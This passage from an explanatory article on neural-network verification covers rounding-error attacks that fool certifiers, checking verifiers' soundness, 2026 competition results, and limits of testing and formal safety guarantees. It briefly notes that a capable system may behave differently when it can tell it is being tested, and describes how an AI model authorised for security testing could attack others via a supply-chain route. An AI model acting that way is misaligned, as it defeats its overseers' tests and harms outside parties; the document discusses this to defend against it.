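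Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers magnify rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. After a similar change to a photograph classifier, it refuted 7.9% of the certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss violations. Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly when the network comes from a developer who isn't trusted.

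Two remedies for rounding error are sound. Murray's certifier requires the leading class to be ahead by more than the sum of L·ε and a proven bound on rounding error throughout the region, where L limits how fast the lead can change. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the exact results are then multiples of 0.01 and every implementation is off by less than 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error.

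Correcting layers that work in rounds need a similar check. For the earlier limit y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, each round of the projection cut the excess to a third. The remaining excess was about 0.00005 if the supplier tested the layer with ten rounds, but it rises to 0.11 if an engineer later cuts the number of rounds to three to save time. A theorem about convergence holds in both cases, so the user also needs to know how many rounds the deployed layer runs. Preferably, the system should also check the sum before it uses each output.

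### Checking the verifier

The bound that a training program tracks can be out of date, so Soletskyi and Dalrymple recomputed theirs with a separate solver. But an independent verifier can also be wrong. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and errors in its mathematics or its code can make it unsound. The Lipschitz theorem that Pauli and colleagues disproved was an error in the mathematics.

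Even a small error of this kind can make a verifier report a false bound. For a ReLU with input v between −1 and 1, the correct upper line is (v + 1)/2. If the verifier omits the 1 and uses v/2, the two upper lines for the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) become x/2 and −x/2. They add up to zero, so the verifier reports that the output never exceeds 0, although it reaches 1.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that looks for errors of this kind. A verifier's developer writes its rule for each type of layer in a special language. ProveSound turns each rule into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that break it. For the faulty line, the solver could return v = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 and the supposed upper bound is 0.5. If no such values exist, the rule is sound for networks of any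 depth.

This covers the rules but not the code that applies them. Singh and colleagues explain that the standard verification libraries are too large and complex for ordinary program verifiers to check directly. Alternatively, the verifier can write out its proof for a much smaller program to check. For the semidefinite bound, for example, the multipliers are the proof, and a checker only has to confirm that they meet the dual's conditions. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for their competition, which does not require them yet.

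### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition's main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The properties included whether image labels stay the same under small pixel changes, the ACAS Xu rules, limits in power grids, and the stability of controllers. The table shows seven of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Reported as proved | Violations found | Share solved | Wrong answers |
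|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

The leading tools are now much better at the easier problems. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas in 2017 Reluplex needed days for a single property. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier.

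The 93.8% depends on the mix of problems, so it is not the chance of success on a new network. Almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 90.9% of the remaining problems. On networks from certified training, it solved 38 of 60, but the organisers had deliberately included hard cases, 30% of which had previously timed out after 1,000 seconds.

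The published totals of wrong answers combine false results with missing or invalid counterexamples. This matters because a false proof can put an unsafe network into use, whereas an invalid counterexample wastes time. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples.

A zero does not mean that every proof was right either. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalised if nobody finds one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

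Some tools give positive results that are not intended as proofs. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and a search, and its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". This applies to all 204 entries in its "proved" column. Anyone who cites a verifier to support a claim should therefore also state the mode in which it ran.

Researchers wrote Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and Vibecheck made no recorded errors. That record is good, but a proof that a separate program can check is stronger evidence that the next answer is correct.

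The organisers also changed how they handle numerical tolerance. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification slightly, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. A supplier should likewise state the tolerance and the software version.

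### What tests can establish

Tests can cover what a proof leaves out, including the real hardware, the sensors, and requirements that only a person can judge. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about 0.1% after 3,000 tests, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

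The calculation is valid only if the developer finalized the network before drawing the test inputs. If the developer repaired failures and reran the same 3,000 tests, passing them is much weaker evidence. A failure rate of 0.1% may also be too high, since a service that answers a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be within the limit.

For a chatbot, the limit must also account for the grader's mistakes. If a grader detects 80% of harmful answers and flags none of 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 0.125% (0.1% divided by 0.8). The high-confidence training methods for language models rely on the same kind of statistical limit.

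None of this covers an adversary, who does not choose inputs at random. If 0.1% of inputs cause a failure, someone who can try inputs freely needs about 1,000 random attempts on average to find one, and usually far fewer with a directed search. A defender can run the same kind of search, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the network complies. In the competition, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. But on a benchmark whose designers had hidden violations from standard searches, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

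For a similar reason, the limit no longer holds if the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose a driving network fails only at unlit crossings, which make up 0.1% of the test images. On a route where they make up 10%, it fails 100 times as often. If no kind of input became more than five times as common, a limit of 0.1% would rise only to 0.5%, but showing this requires knowing how the new conditions differ from the test conditions.

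### Whether specifications can capture safety in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to general AI systems. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

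One reason to seek a guarantee is that testing has limits, since a highly capable system will meet situations its testers never imagined and may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. An explicit world model also exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in a network's weights, so outsiders can examine and dispute them. If the model is probabilistic, the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm. The specification doesn't have to capture all human values. For a system with a defined task, ruling out a few catastrophic outcomes is much easier. AI systems could help write the models and proofs, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

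Soletskyi and Dalrymple's experiment on the spheres was a small step towards the verifier. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, address the possibility that the world model is wrong by keeping many candidate models and judging an action by cautious but plausible ones. Suppose one model has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts 20%. The average risk is about 2%, so a limit of 5% would allow the action. A rule that applies the same limit to the highest risk predicted by any model with a probability of at least 5% would block it, because that risk is 20%. The approach still needs the true model to be among the candidates, and it takes the specification as given.

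Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give certainty only about symbols, so claims about the physical world remain estimates. The most worrying harms involve systems such as the human body or a whole society, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a strong proof. Better verifiers would not help, since the errors would lie in the model of the world. If that model were made cautious enough to allow for everything that might follow from an answer to a chemistry question, the verifier would approve hardly any answers.

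The evidence from ACAS Xu partly supports both sides. Its rules for single decisions were precise but did not rule out collisions, and a better specification, covering whole flight paths, revealed the problem. That worked because the motion of two aircraft is easy to model.

Staying within an authorised scope is much harder to specify. Suppose a company authorises an AI model to look for security weaknesses in the company's computers but forbids it from ever attacking anyone else's.

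Part of this requirement is easy to formalise. A firewall can guarantee that a model connects only to a list of permitted addresses. However, a supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim later installs, so a model could carry one out through a permitted server. To rule this out, the specification would have to define which changes to software are malicious, and the world model would have to predict who will install the software and what will happen when they do. A developer could instead forbid the model to publish any software. That rule is simple to enforce, but it cannot be applied to a model whose job includes publishing software.
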